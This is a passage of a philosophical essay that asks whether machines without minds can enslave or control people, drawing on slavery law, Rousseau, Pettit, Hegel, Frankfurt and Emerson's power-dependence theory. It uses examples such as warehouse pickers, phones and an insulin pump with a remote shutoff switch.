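# Dependence, Enslavement and Control: Can a System Without Conscious Thought Control People?

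## What does it mean to say that machines enslave people?

People have complained since the early industrial age that they are slaves to their machines, and the complaint still appears in science fiction and in everyday grumbling about phones. Some who make it mean that people could no longer live as they do without machines. Others mean that machines now set the pace and content of human work, or that machines might one day rule as a human master does. A common reply is that relying on a tool differs from being ruled by it, and that something that neither thinks nor wants anything cannot rule anyone. Whether this reply succeeds is partly a question for political philosophy, which studies power and freedom, and partly one for the philosophy of mind and control theory, the mathematics and engineering behind devices such as thermostats and autopilots.

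One of two present-day examples discussed by the philosopher Michael LaBossiere is the picker, who takes products off the shelves for shipping in a warehouse such as Amazon's. A robot may bring the shelf, but a person still has to pick the product from it. People have poor memories and get bored with picking, so a computer gives each picker instructions, and the picker reports back to it when done. The journalist Emily Guendelsberger took such a job and had to carry a scanner gun at her waist. According to The New Republic, it tracked her location and identified which of hundreds of thousands of items she had to fetch. Other companies also use computers to direct warehouse workers. A researcher who went to work in a "big box" warehouse in 2006 wrote for LSE that a computer coordinated the work of 200 people there. Half a million cases moved through the building each day, and the workers could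 get through a shift barely speaking to one another.

LaBossiere's other example is the person who answers every beep and buzz of a phone, ignores the people nearby to do so, and organises life around the device. LaBossiere thinks the phone is a better case for enslavement than the warehouse, but explains that both are easy to dismiss as metaphor. The warehouse computers act for Amazon's owners, who are presumably human. The pickers earn wages, and neither Amazon nor its machines own them. Phone users obey willingly, could switch the phone off, and own it. LaBossiere then partly retracts the dismissal of the phone example, because other people designed phones to entice users into attending to them, and the result may deserve to be called bondage.

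These reasons concern pay, ownership, the freedom to stop, and the people behind the machine, and none of them depends on whether the machine has a mind.

### Earlier uses of the language

The anarchist Emma Goldman (1910), in *Anarchism*, warned that if Americans continued in "machine subserviency", their slavery would be more complete than their bondage to the King had been. Her complaint was against the factory owners and the system that kept them in place, although she also called the machine the worker's "master of steel and iron". In the surrounding pages she attacked private property, centralised production and the businessmen who ran it, whom she blamed for 50,000 deaths and 100,000 injuries in a single year. Her remedy was voluntary associations in which people would choose their own work.

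Marx and Engels wrote this way before Goldman. *The Communist Manifesto* (1848) describes factory workers as "enslaved by the machine", by the overseer and, above all, by the manufacturer. The ranking matters because of how Marx and Engels viewed workers who smashed machinery and burned factories early in their struggle. They thought these workers were attacking the instruments of production when they should have attacked the conditions under which owners used them.

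In an 1863 letter that appears in the University of Oxford's *Related to Speculation regarding the future evolution of mind*, the English novelist Samuel Butler warned that machines were gaining ground and that more men every day were "bound down as slaves to tend them". He did not mention an owner of the machines in that passage. He also remarked that machines still depended on people to continue their species, so the dependence ran both ways. Butler did not explain why tending a machine would make someone its slave.

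### Slavery in the strict sense

Calling an enslavement metaphorical implies that the word has a literal meaning that doesn't fit the case. International law has a literal definition, which Allain traces in *Slavery Convention* to a 1926 League of Nations treaty. Under that treaty, a slave is a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Diplomats kept the substance of this definition in a second convention in 1956 and in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court.

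The treaty's wording seems to require an owner, and it was once unclear whether anyone could be a slave in a country whose law no longer allowed one person to own another. International courts now agree that someone can. Allain explains that in the treaty's phrase "status or condition", judges read "status" as a matter of law and "condition" as a matter of fact. In 2016 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the powers of ownership must today mean control that significantly deprives a person of liberty, with the intention of exploitation.

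The court took that reading from *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery* (2012), written by a group of scholars called the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery. The Network looks for possession, which means that one person controls another as if controlling an object, for a period whose end the victim cannot foresee. Evidence of possession includes selling people, lending them for profit, leaving them to an heir, or making them work for little or no pay. Withholding someone's identity papers can be a means of control even without physical restraint. The Network expressly excludes employers' legitimate decisions about managing their workers, which covers most of what happens to a picker.

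A second definition, from sociology, leaves out ownership. In *Slavery and Social Death*, Patterson (1982) compared slaveholding societies across history and defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Violence was fundamental to slavery. Patterson knew of no slaveholding society that did without the whip, and people were typically enslaved instead of being killed in war or as punishment. Natal alienation means the loss of every recognised tie of birth. Slaves had parents, partners and children, but the law did not uphold those bonds, and a master could break them by selling one member of a family. Slaves were dishonoured because they had no power, and no social existence except through their master.

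Patterson argues that property is "in no way" one of the elements of slavery. Part of the case for this is that in many societies masters controlled debt-servants as completely as they controlled slaves, and could sell them too, yet the children of debt-servants almost never inherited their condition, because debt-servants had kept their claims on family and community.

Neither the picker nor the phone user is a slave by either definition. Nobody can sell or bequeath them, they keep their families and their names, and the picker goes home after the shift. LaBossiere's conclusion is therefore right, though some of the reasons for it are weaker than they look. The lack of an owner is weak evidence that the picker is not a slave, since courts find slavery where there is no legal title and Patterson's definition does not mention title. A wage is also weak evidence if it is small enough. Phone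 users own their phones, but owning a thing does not guarantee being its master. Francis, in *Transcendental Cosmopolitanism*, quotes Patterson on rulers who relied so totally on the eunuchs they owned that they often ended up under the eunuchs' domination, although eunuchs, unlike phones, were people with plans of their own. LaBossiere has a stronger reason in the fact that phone users could switch the device off. Pickers could also quit, though LaBossiere does not mention this. How much either point proves depends on what people would lose by switching off or quitting.

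### The argument in steps

The common reply goes further than LaBossiere does, because it rules out enslavement by machines in general. Set out in full, it runs:

1. People depend on machines.
2. Dependence is not enslavement.
3. Enslavement needs a controller.
4. A controller needs goals or conscious thought.
5. Machines have neither.
6. So machines cannot enslave people.

Several of these words need defining before anyone can judge the argument. *Dependence* means needing something to live or act as one does, so that losing it would leave one worse off. *Influence* means affecting what someone does, believes or wants, whether or not anything is steering the result; rain influences whether people go for a walk. (Patterson uses the word more narrowly, for one person's capacity to change how another sees his own interests, and counts it as a facet of power.) *Control* requires more than influence.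 It means bringing something to a particular state and keeping it there by correcting departures, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature, and a *controller* is whatever does the correcting. Lawyers who write of control "tantamount to possession" mean something stricter, a hold over a whole person.

*Domination* is subjection to a power that its holder can use at will and that one cannot check. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which treats domination as the opposite of freedom, add that the holder need never use the power. A slaveholder who leaves his slaves alone still dominates them. An *agent* is something that acts on its own beliefs and desires, or on states that play the same role. *Consciousness* is having experience, which means there is something it is like to be the conscious thing. This is true of a person with a toothache but presumably not of a hammer.

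### Which steps can one reject?

"Dependence, Enslavement and Control" argues that machines enslave no one because every enslaver is a controller, every controller has goals or conscious thought, and no machine has either. It also grants that the people who complain of enslavement have noticed a real dependence on machines, but denies that this dependence proves their point. A reader could reject these remarks about dependence without affecting the argument about controllers. If the claim about controllers is false, the argument fails to rule out that machines enslave people, but it doesn't follow that they do.

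The two cases give some reason to doubt that people depend on machines, even though the claim seems obvious. A picker needs a wage to live, and needs the scanner only because the employer has made it a condition of earning that wage, so the picker depends on the employer. Many phone users might find a week without the phone easier than they feared. Someone could accept these points and still accept every other step of the argument.

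Butler's letter blurs the line between dependence and enslavement. Slavery itself gives evidence that the two differ, and this evidence doesn't rely on any view about minds or machines. Patterson, following Hegel, notes that a master's total domination can turn into extreme dependence on the slave. Yet in many important slaveholding societies, especially in the Islamic world, slaves produced nothing and lived at their masters' expense. Who depended on whom varied from place to place without changing who was the slave.

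Political philosophers disagree about whether enslavement needs a controller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), the republicans Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that anyone who is dominated has a master, who must be a particular agent or organised group. Patterson's history fits this view, since even where a temple formally owned the slaves, a specific individual exercised the master's power. Other writers locate domination in social structures. Nineteenth-century labour reformers argued that workers without land or tools had to find a boss, and that this necessity made them less free even before any particular boss hired them. The fact that bad weather dominates people only metaphorically does not settle the dispute, because people make markets and laws but not the weather. Someone who holds the structural view can accept that warehouse software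 has no mind and still call the arrangement domination.

The requirement of "goals or conscious thought" is ambiguous. It could mean that a controller must have goals, must be conscious, or must have at least one of the two. The law of slavery seems to require a mind. In the Kunarac appeal, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an enslaver must intentionally exercise a power of ownership, according to the Case Matrix Network, and the Bellagio–Harvard definition also includes an intent to exploit. If intent requires a mind, it follows almost by definition that a mindless machine cannot be a slaveholder in law. But judges framed these rules to decide when to convict human beings, not to establish what control requires in general. An engineer can cite the thermostat, which controls temperature without thinking, to deny that control requires conscious thought. That leaves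 the wider question of whether a machine with no mind could control or dominate people without being a slaveholder in the strict sense.

"Machines have neither" likewise makes two claims. Philosophy Now's *Can AI Teach Our Grandmothers To Suck Eggs* states flatly that artificial intelligence has no sentience, but many people who would agree are less sure about goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "algo-bosses" in warehousing and delivery, programs that assign workloads and can cut a worker's paid hours, or end the job, when the worker falls short of efficiency standards that the programs generated. The workers typically have no way to contest this. Some observers will say that such a program has a goal, though it feels nothing, while others will say that the goal is the company's and the program merely serves it. If the program does have a goal, that is a problem for the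 argument only if a controller doesn't also have to be conscious.

Even if we grant every step, the conclusion is only about machines. People may still use machines to hold others in something like servitude, which is what Marx, Engels and Goldman alleged. Goldman could have accepted all six lines and kept her whole case against the factory owners, provided she treated the "master of steel and iron" as a figure of speech.

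## Why is depending on a tool different from being enslaved by it?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile* (1762) offers a classic defence of the claim that dependence is not enslavement. Rousseau separates dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on people, which comes from society. He argues that dependence on things neither harms freedom nor breeds vices, while dependence on people breeds every vice and leads master and slave to corrupt each other. If he is right, someone could need a machine every hour of the day and be no less free, provided that nobody could use the machine to rule them.

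Depending on a tool differs from being enslaved by it because things have no will. Nobody can obey or defy a river, and resenting it is pointless. Rousseau thought that people naturally put up with necessity but not with the ill will of others, and he saw this in small children. A child who hears that there is none left of something accepts it unless he suspects a lie, but if he hears that he may not have any, he knows that someone is refusing him and may beg or cry until that person gives in. Adults who give in teach him to command. Rousseau had known children so used to getting what they wanted that they took any refusal for rebellion, and one such child beats the table as though it had disobeyed him.

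Rousseau thought a person could need even other people without obeying them. He wanted this for Emile, who as a small boy cannot help needing adults. Emile's tutor therefore refuses things reluctantly but never takes a refusal back, so that the boy treats it as a physical obstacle, like a wall.

This doesn't make it good to need a lot of things. Rousseau called anyone weak whose needs exceed their strength, even a conqueror or a god, and he traced unhappiness to wanting more than one can get. He would probably have thought a man who couldn't get through a morning without five machines both weak and miserable. But being weak is different from being a slave, because dependence concerns what people need, while freedom, for Rousseau, concerns whether they do their own will or someone else's. Needs threaten that freedom when people can meet them only by pleasing somebody.

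*A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will* (Hatch, 2024) describes the problem that people in society need one another's cooperation, so they are subject to one another's wills and seem to be unfree. Rousseau proposed to put law in the place of individuals and give it more force than any one person's will. If human laws were as inflexible as the laws of nature, he argued, depending on people would become like depending on things. For example, a tenant whose landlord can evict her on a whim has to keep him happy. If neither side can break the lease, she still needs the landlord's flat, but she can plan around the lease as a farmer plans around the winter.

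The comparison with nature is limited because laws, unlike gravity, are written by people. The rules that upheld slavery were laws too, and enforcing them without exception would not have freed anyone. Inflexibility protects people from whims, but not from a rule that somebody wrote for his own benefit. Rousseau argued that the law must express the general will, which is roughly what citizens will in common rather than what each wants privately. Under such a law, he thought, each person would obey only himself. Modern republicans tend to ask only that people be able to contest the power they live under.

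### A master who never interferes

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes three conditions for domination from Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

For Pettit, interference includes stopping someone, attaching a penalty to an option, and misleading people about their options. Interference is arbitrary when those who interfere can do so at will, without having to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A court that fines a driver under a law that drivers can challenge need not be acting arbitrarily, even if the driver hates the fine. The third condition excludes choices that were never open to a person, such as whether to fly by flapping their arms.

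The slaveholder who leaves his slaves alone meets the first condition, which requires only a capacity. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, takes this case of the kindly master from the Roman republicans. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master is willing to let him. Pettit compares the master to a doorkeeper who has left every door open and could shut any of them, and he calls this "standby" control. (That is a looser sense of control than the thermostat's, since the doorkeeper is not correcting anything.)

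This slave is not free merely because nobody is interfering with him. According to IEET's *Freedom*, Pettit argues that if he were, a slave could become free by flattering his master into leaving him alone. That is absurd, since having to flatter someone for permission to live one's life is a large part of what is wrong with slavery.

Other philosophers doubt that the kindly master is possible. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, argues that a slave can no more have a non-interfering master than a prisoner can have a non-interfering cell. The walls of a cell restrict a prisoner even while he sits still. If they interfered only when he pushed against them, he could free himself by not moving. Goldwater argues that being a slave likewise restricts a person's choices whether or not the master ever steps in, so the older idea of freedom as non-interference can explain slavery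 after all. This dispute is important to theories of freedom but matters little to the question about tools, because on either account a person has power over the slave. A carpenter's need for a hammer does not by itself give anyone such power over the carpenter.

Thomas Hobbes held that any external obstacle takes away people's freedom if it stops them from doing what they want, so a flooded road can do this as well as a guard can. Pettit agrees that floods and illnesses limit what people can do, and he wants the state to do something about such limits. But he thinks that only another agent's power makes a choice unfree in the proper sense. On this view, enslavement is an extreme form of subjection to someone else's will, and needing something, however badly, does not amount to that. People's need for a machine does not show whether the machine could itself be an agent with power over them.

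### Masters who need their slaves

If need and subjection are different, a person should sometimes need someone who is subject to him. The German philosopher Hegel (1807) described such a case in *The Phenomenology of Mind*. Two people each want the other to recognise them as independent, and they fight to the death over it. If one died, the survivor would have nobody left to recognise him, so the fight can end in recognition only if one of them values his life too much to go on. He becomes the bondsman, and the other becomes his master.

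From then on the bondsman works on things and the master enjoys them. The master now needs the bondsman for both goods and recognition, but the recognition disappoints him because it comes from someone he has made dependent, when he wanted it from someone independent. The bondsman, meanwhile, gives lasting shape to the things he works on, recognises himself in them and discovers that he has a "mind of his own".

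Although the master needs the bondsman's labour, he is not the bondsman's slave, because he still has that labour at his disposal. When Hegel writes that bondage will turn into true independence, he is describing how the bondsman comes to understand himself while still serving the master.

Cambridge University Press cautions that Hegel's word *Knechtschaft* does not necessarily mean slavery, although the bondsman has no rights and no contract. It adds that some recent scholars deny that the chapter is about social practices. Patterson's history of real masters supports the point whether or not Hegel was writing about actual slavery.

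Rousseau would have been less willing to call such a master free. In *Emile* he describes domination as servile when it rests on opinion, because a ruler who governs through other people's beliefs has to humour those beliefs, and then his ministers and their clerks and mistresses too. He may keep saying "We want", but he will do what others want. Rousseau has a point, and Patterson's eunuchs, who often came to dominate the rulers who owned them, are an example. But by Pettit's conditions, a minister has power over a king when he can deceive or obstruct him as he pleases. A king could need his ministers just as much and still be safe from them if they were unable to do this.

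Hegel also complicates Rousseau's claim that dependence on things is harmless. He writes that the bondsman is kept in bondage by his attachment to life and to the things that sustain it, which Hegel calls "his chain". But this attachment enslaves the bondsman only because a master uses it to control him. Without a master, he would still depend on food but would not be enslaved.

### One pump, with and without a switch

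A woman with type 1 diabetes who wears an insulin pump depends on it about as heavily as anyone can depend on a tool. Without insulin her blood sugar rises, which can lead to coma and death. She has to carry the pump, charge it and worry about it breaking. But if she owns it, fills it and sets it herself, and it has no wireless connection, she doesn't have to please anyone to keep it running. It delivers her insulin whatever she says and however she votes.

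Now imagine a switch that lets the maker turn the pump off from its offices whenever it likes. She needs the pump exactly as much as before, but all of Pettit's conditions now hold. The maker has the capacity to interfere in choices that were hers to make, such as whether to criticise the company in public or refuse a higher fee. If no law or contract obliges it to consider her interests, it can interfere as it pleases. Even if the people at the company are kind and never touch the switch, she has reason to watch her words, because she now relies on their kindness.

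The remedies also differ. Against a breakdown, the patient wants a spare pump. Against the maker's power, a promise not to stop the pump is not enough, because the maker might break it. Sparrow argues similarly that people would be unfree under an imagined superintelligent machine that could harm them, even if it never wanted to. They would need a machine that could not act against their interests. For the pump, this means removing either the switch or the maker's discretion over it. A law could remove that discretion by allowing the maker to stop a pump only after a regulator had found a dangerous defect, and only once the patient had a replacement and a chance to appeal. This is close to what Rousseau hoped law could do, with the addition of the right of challenge that Pettit demands.

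Real insulin pumps have failed without anyone choosing it. Hackaday's *Software bug results in insulin pump injuries, spurs recall* (2024) describes a fault that made a phone app for Tandem's pumps crash. Apple's operating system kept relaunching the app, which reconnected to the pump over Bluetooth each time, until the pump's battery ran down and the insulin stopped. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received over 200 reports of injuries, though none of a coma or death. Those patients were harmed more than the woman whose pump maker leaves the switch alone, but the bug did not put them in anybody's power. A tool can therefore be unsafe to depend on even if it does not enslave its users.

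A case from 2019 is harder to classify. The FDA warned that a person nearby could connect wirelessly to certain Medtronic pumps and change their settings, according to the American College of Physicians (2019). Medtronic could not update those models, so it gave patients alternative pumps. The FDA knew of no patients harmed this way. Pettit accepts that a mugger can dominate someone through a passing opportunity, but he treats domination as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how difficult and dangerous it would be to interfere. By that standard, a stranger with the right equipment who had to get near the patient, break into the pump and risk prison would have some power over her, but much less than a company with a switch and no legal constraints.

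The woman's need still matters, because the maker's switch would hardly affect her if she could do without the pump. Pettit also lists ill health among the things that can leave a person open to domination. But she needed the first pump just as much, and nobody had power over her through it.

### An addict with no master

Rousseau's claim that dependence on things does no harm to freedom seems false for some drug addicts. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined one in a 1971 essay, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). This addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it, but he always fails. No one is making him take the drug.

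Frankfurt explains the addict's trouble by looking at his desires about his own desires. The addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, but the addict acts on the craving every time. He can therefore say, strangely but meaningfully, that what moves him is "a force other than his own" and that he takes the drug against his will. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton" addict, who has the same craving and whose will is not free either, but who does not care which of his desires he acts on.

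Rousseau's claim is therefore too sweeping. People who depend on a thing can lose their freedom of the will, which for Frankfurt means being free to have the will they want. The slave has lost social freedom, which is all Pettit says he is discussing. He sets aside free will and the kind of freedom that weakness of will reduces. A person can lose either sort of freedom and keep the other. Frankfurt points out that depriving people of the freedom to act need not undermine the freedom of their will, so a slave's will could be free in his sense. An unwilling addict lacks that freedom but may be a citizen whom nobody can push around.

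A craving also differs from a master in that the addict cannot flatter it or move it to pity. Frankfurt adds that both of the conflicting desires are the addict's own. When he takes the drug, he acts on his own desire, not on an outside influence with the same aim. If a dealer is the only source of the drug and can withhold it at will, the addict has something like a master, even though his craving may be no stronger than before.

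Many complaints about phones make sense on this model. Someone who wants to stop checking their phone at dinner but checks it anyway is in a milder version of the unwilling addict's position. Calling this enslavement uses the word in an extended sense. But the complaint is about the user's own will, so replying that phones have no minds doesn't answer it.

In his introduction to the collection, Watson identifies a gap in Frankfurt's account. He thinks Frankfurt explains what is wrong with compulsive desires but not what is wrong with brainwashing, because Frankfurt does not ask where people's higher-order desires came from. Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to be content, might have exactly the wills they want, in which case they would count as free. A phone user who is delighted to be glued to the screen also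 passes Frankfurt's test. If a company worked hard to produce that delight, its role needs examining too.

### Things that people make and own

Emile learns his lessons mostly from hard ground, cold weather and his own lack of strength. People today depend largely on manufactured things, many of which still belong to someone other than the user. One could object that depending on a modern thing always means depending on people, so Rousseau's distinction, however sound, hardly ever applies.

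*Emile* itself supports this objection. The tutor gives no orders and lets the boy run up against physical limits, but he also arranges those limits. Rousseau observes that because a child does not know what is possible, a tutor can widen or narrow the limits around him at will and lead him anywhere without complaint. Emile believes he depends on things, but he actually depends on the man who arranges them. The tutor means well, as the kindly master did, but Emile is worse off than the slave in one respect, because he doesn't know there is anyone to object to.

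Goldwater anticipates the objection that only human agency can take away freedom, and replies that people design and maintain jails to do exactly that. People can therefore use a thing with no will, such as a prison wall, to hold others captive.

Still, the maker of a thing does not necessarily control the people who use it. Once a carpenter has bought a hammer, the manufacturer can do nothing to him with it. The woman's first pump had a maker too. The jail is different because people keep it locked. The test is whether somebody can now use the thing, at will, to change what its user is able to do. Connected devices give somebody that power more often than hammers do, because the company that sold them can often keep altering them after the sale.

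Under a looser test, the bare possibility that other people might withhold something would be enough for domination. Everyone would then dominate everyone, and there would be no point in complaining about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as the problem of "cheap domination". The political theorist Keith Dowding gave a version of it in which some coalition of others could always stop a person from doing what they want. For example, the students in a lecture hall could drive out the professor if they all rose at once. Republicans reply that no student has reason to expect the others to join in, so the professor can ignore the possibility. But a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet can't ignore the diners and staff, because each of them can count on the rest to help throw him out.

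The same reasoning applies to the woman with the pump, who still needs other people to make her insulin. In principle, they could all stop tomorrow. But if she can buy from several independent makers, and none could cut her off alone, that possibility gives nobody power over her. A single supplier, or several that had agreed to act together, could have that power.

David Hume's life suggests that depending on many people can even make someone more independent. A Liberty Fund essay (2024) contrasts him with Rousseau on this point. The division of labour freed Hume from doing a carpenter's work, so he could live as a writer. He described himself as becoming "not only independent, but opulent", in circumstances that Rousseau would have called dependence. Hume was probably right about carpenters, since he could always find another one, but a warehouse picker may find it harder to replace an employer.

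## When does dependence give one side power over the other?

Hume could do without any particular carpenter because there were others. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on facts of this kind. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he argued that power is a feature of a relationship, and that each party's power comes from the other's dependence. He criticized researchers for asking who in a town had power, as though it were a personal trait, when the same man may bully his brother and be terrified of his boss.

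He put this as an equation. If A and B are two people or groups, the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

Pab = Dba

A's power over B here means the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can help B get, and falls as B finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson left the exact formula to be worked out by experiment, but he insisted on taking the drawbacks of the alternatives into account. A worker who could get an equally good job only by moving to another city depends more on the present employer than one who could get it across the road.

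A normally needs something from B too, so B also has power over A, equal to A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab). Subtracting B's power from A's gives A's *power advantage*. If the two are equal, neither side has an advantage, but both may still have a great deal of power. Emerson compares two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, the Chicago students who committed a murder together in 1924. He treats both relationships as balanced, although Leopold and Loeb had far more power over each other.

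### Putting numbers on it

A small company might use an outside translation service worth 100 a month to it. Without the service, the company's own staff could do translations worth 90, so losing it would leave the company 10 a month worse off. The supplier can raise its price or make other demands, but if these leave the company more than 10 a month worse off, it will do better by leaving.

Now suppose the staff stop translating because the service does it for them. After a few years they are out of practice, and their own translations are worth only 30. The company would now lose 70 if it gave up the service. The service has not improved, and the supplier may have done nothing to cause this, but the supplier can now make demands seven times as large before the company has reason to leave.

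The supplier depends on the company too. If losing this customer would cost it 5, its power advantage has grown from 5 to 65. (Emerson did not say that dependence is a simple subtraction. The numbers only show which way things move.)

Emerson identified four ways in which such a relationship can become more equal. The company could decide to care less about translation. It could find an alternative, for instance by retraining its staff or hiring a rival service. It could make the supplier value its custom more, which people often do by giving the stronger party status or praise. Or the supplier could lose its own alternatives, as happens when customers band together. The supplier can easily ignore one customer worth 5, but it could lose 5,000 if a thousand such customers act together. Emerson's example is organised labour, and he thought Marx was asking for this when he called on the workers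 of the world to unite.

The weaker party can also change its values so that giving in hurts less. Emerson calls this *cost reduction* and suggests that it helps explain why members of low castes sometimes seem to give up their freedom painlessly. It makes a bad relationship more bearable but no more equal. If the company persuaded itself that its supplier's demands were reasonable, it would suffer less, but losing the service would still cost it 70.

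### What a bridge cannot do

Suppose a town would lose 70 if its only bridge fell down. The town depends on the bridge as much as the company depends on its supplier, but the bridge cannot use that dependence to demand anything from the town. This is consistent with Emerson's theory, because his parties are always people or groups, and he explains the link between dependence and power by each party's ability to "grant or deny" what the other wants.

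A tollkeeper with a gate has the same kind of power over the town as the maker with a switch had over the woman with the insulin pump. The town's need for the bridge hasn't grown, but whether people can cross now depends on how they behave towards him.

Large-scale failures differ in the same way. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) uses *apraxia*, a medical term for the inability to make coordinated movements, for what happens when one part of a complex technical system fails and the rest stops or falls into chaos. His examples are the 1965 blackout on the American East Coast, which was an accident, and the energy crisis after the 1973 war in the Middle East, which followed from deliberate action. Both showed how much people depended on energy, but concessions could have ended only the 1973 shortage, because Arab oil producers had cut supplies to put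 pressure on countries that supported Israel.

A supply can depend on people's behaviour without anyone being able to exploit it. If an old bridge would collapse under a 20-tonne lorry, drivers of heavy lorries will take another route. The bridge's weakness changes their route, but nobody can use it to make them do anything else. If a council official could lower the legal weight limit whenever a haulier complained about the council, the official would be in the tollkeeper's position. Dependence therefore seems to give usable power when the supply responds to what people do and someone or something can set the terms.

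Crossing can be conditional without a tollkeeper present. An automatic barrier that lifts only for cars with a valid pass still blocks other cars when everyone responsible for it is asleep. Each refusal can therefore happen without a conscious gatekeeper, though who holds the power behind the barrier is a separate question.

A supplier also has to be able to bear the loss from refusing a customer. If the tollkeeper lives on the tolls of a single haulage firm, turning its lorries away will hurt him about as much as it hurts the firm. This is why Emerson measured how much each side depends on the other. Like Pettit, he thought power could exist without being used.

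Emerson thought power could extend beyond the matter on which the weaker party depends. Someone who needs another person's love and respect, for example, might follow that person into crime. The tollkeeper, likewise, could use his gate to influence an election. A coalition of other people can stop him. In Emerson's example, a university dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would take the professor's side. Emerson calls power within such limits *authority*. A law that let the tollkeeper refuse only drivers who had not paid would limit him in the same way.

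Dependence is not the only source of power. The philosopher Seth Lazar describes *power over* someone as the ability to affect their interests, their options, or their beliefs and desires. In one example from *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024), Alice can exercise power over Bob by breaking his arm, even though Bob doesn't need anything from her in the ordinary sense. Emerson thought his idea of dependence covered most if not all kinds of power, so he might have replied that Bob depends on Alice for an unbroken arm. That makes the theory more general, but only by stretching the word until everyone depends on every stranger who might hit them. It is simpler to say that people can gain power over others either by supplying what they need or by being able to hurt them, which means that a machine nobody needed might still be dangerous.

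### Drifting into dependence

The translation company became dependent without deciding to, because its staff stopped practising. Several writers have argued that humanity could do the same on a much larger scale and then be unable to go back.

Samuel Butler complained in an 1863 letter that people were becoming slaves to machines, and he developed the argument in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The country of Erewhon has destroyed most of its machines under the influence of a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". Its author claims that if people lost every machine, down to their knives and clothes, and forgot how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. He expects machines to go from servants to masters by steps too small to notice, not by force. People look after machines because they benefit from doing so, and anyone who fails to adopt a better machine falls behind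 competitors who do.

Butler has another Erewhonian writer reply that machines are only extra limbs. On this view, a spade lengthens the forearm of the man who digs with it, and people differ from other animals in that many of their limbs are separate from their bodies, so needing a machine is no more slavery than needing a leg.

The reply works better for a spade that the digger owns than for a limb that somebody else can remove. The second writer partly admits this when he classifies people by how many limbs they can command and finds that only millionaires have them all, which implies that everyone else borrows or rents some of theirs. He also worries that people's bodies will waste away if machines do everything for them. Someone who accepts that machines are limbs can therefore still believe that people will become helpless without them and that whoever owns them will benefit.

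A darker version of the drift argument appeared in the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician and terrorist known as the Unabomber. It became better known in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted it in an essay for Wired. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) noted that people had pounced on this quotation, although Joy's main concern was technology that could copy itself destructively. Joy's essay badly disappointed Kilty, whose critique *Bill Joy's Fears* (2000) summarised the premise as the idea that humanity could let itself "drift into dependency on machines", and counted software among the machines.

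Kaczynski thought people would leave more and more decisions to machines because machines would make better ones. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complicated for any human to make. People would then be unable to turn off the machines, because doing so would amount to suicide. The machines would be in effective control without people having chosen to hand over power or the machines having seized it.

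The last step does not follow from the earlier ones. Humanity cannot turn off farming either, since billions of people would starve, but it would be odd to conclude that wheat fields are in effective control. Being unable to give something up shows only that losing it would do great harm. Kaczynski has a better point about decisions. Unlike a wheat field, a program that runs a power grid might issue instructions that people must follow to keep the lights on, which would make their electricity supply conditional on their behaviour. Whether the program controls them then depends on what it does when they disobey and on who can change its instructions, and Kaczynski's passage does not establish either.

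It is easier to see how people could end up unable to go back. Winner quotes the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim, who ran an institution for severely disturbed children and tried to think carefully about each new device before introducing it. The benefits were always obvious, but the drawbacks often became clear only after long use, when the staff relied on the device so much that each drawback seemed too small to justify giving it up. Together, the drawbacks had made life in the institution worse, even though nobody had threatened Bettelheim and each decision had been reasonable.

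In *Technical Difficulties*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Gray (2020) goes further and argues that depending on technology is itself a way of being controlled by it. Gray writes that autonomy "is not taken, it is relinquished" in exchange for convenience. In one of his two imaginary examples, Jack leaves his smartphone at home, can't find his way round a traffic jam and gets lost. In the other, Jill applies for a job as a receptionist after her husband loses his, and the firm turns her away because she can't use a computer.

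These cases have less in common than Gray suggests. Jack is worse off without his phone, though less so if he had kept up his sense of direction, but nothing is making him do what it wants. The firm does have power over Jill, because she needs a wage and it can refuse her one. It has made computer skills a condition of employment. If she learns to use a computer, she will do so to satisfy employers, and the computer will gain nothing from it.

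Gray also cites the rise in smartphone ownership among Americans, from 35% in 2011 to 81% in a 2019 survey, as a sign that people need these devices more than they want them. But ownership figures can't separate need from desire. To do that, researchers would have to ask what people would lose by going without a phone, and how much of that loss would come from others now expecting them to have one.

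In *The public and its problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey gave a different account of what goes wrong. He compared modern man to a child who has got hold of immensely powerful tools and does good or harm with them largely by accident. The instrument becomes a master, he wrote, "not because it has a will but because man has not". Lazar uses the passage as an epigraph.

This answers the claim that only something with a will can be a master, but partly by changing what "master" means. If nobody is steering a boat, the current determines where it goes. The passengers are in trouble even though the current has no intended destination, but it also won't change to stop them if they start to row. Dewey's image suggests that people could lose control of their tools without being controlled by them. The remedy is also different, because people who have merely failed to decide what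 they want can begin by deciding, without having to escape a master or limit his power.

### When people change their goals to suit their tools

Deciding may be harder if the tools have already affected what people want. Winner called this *reverse adaptation*, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

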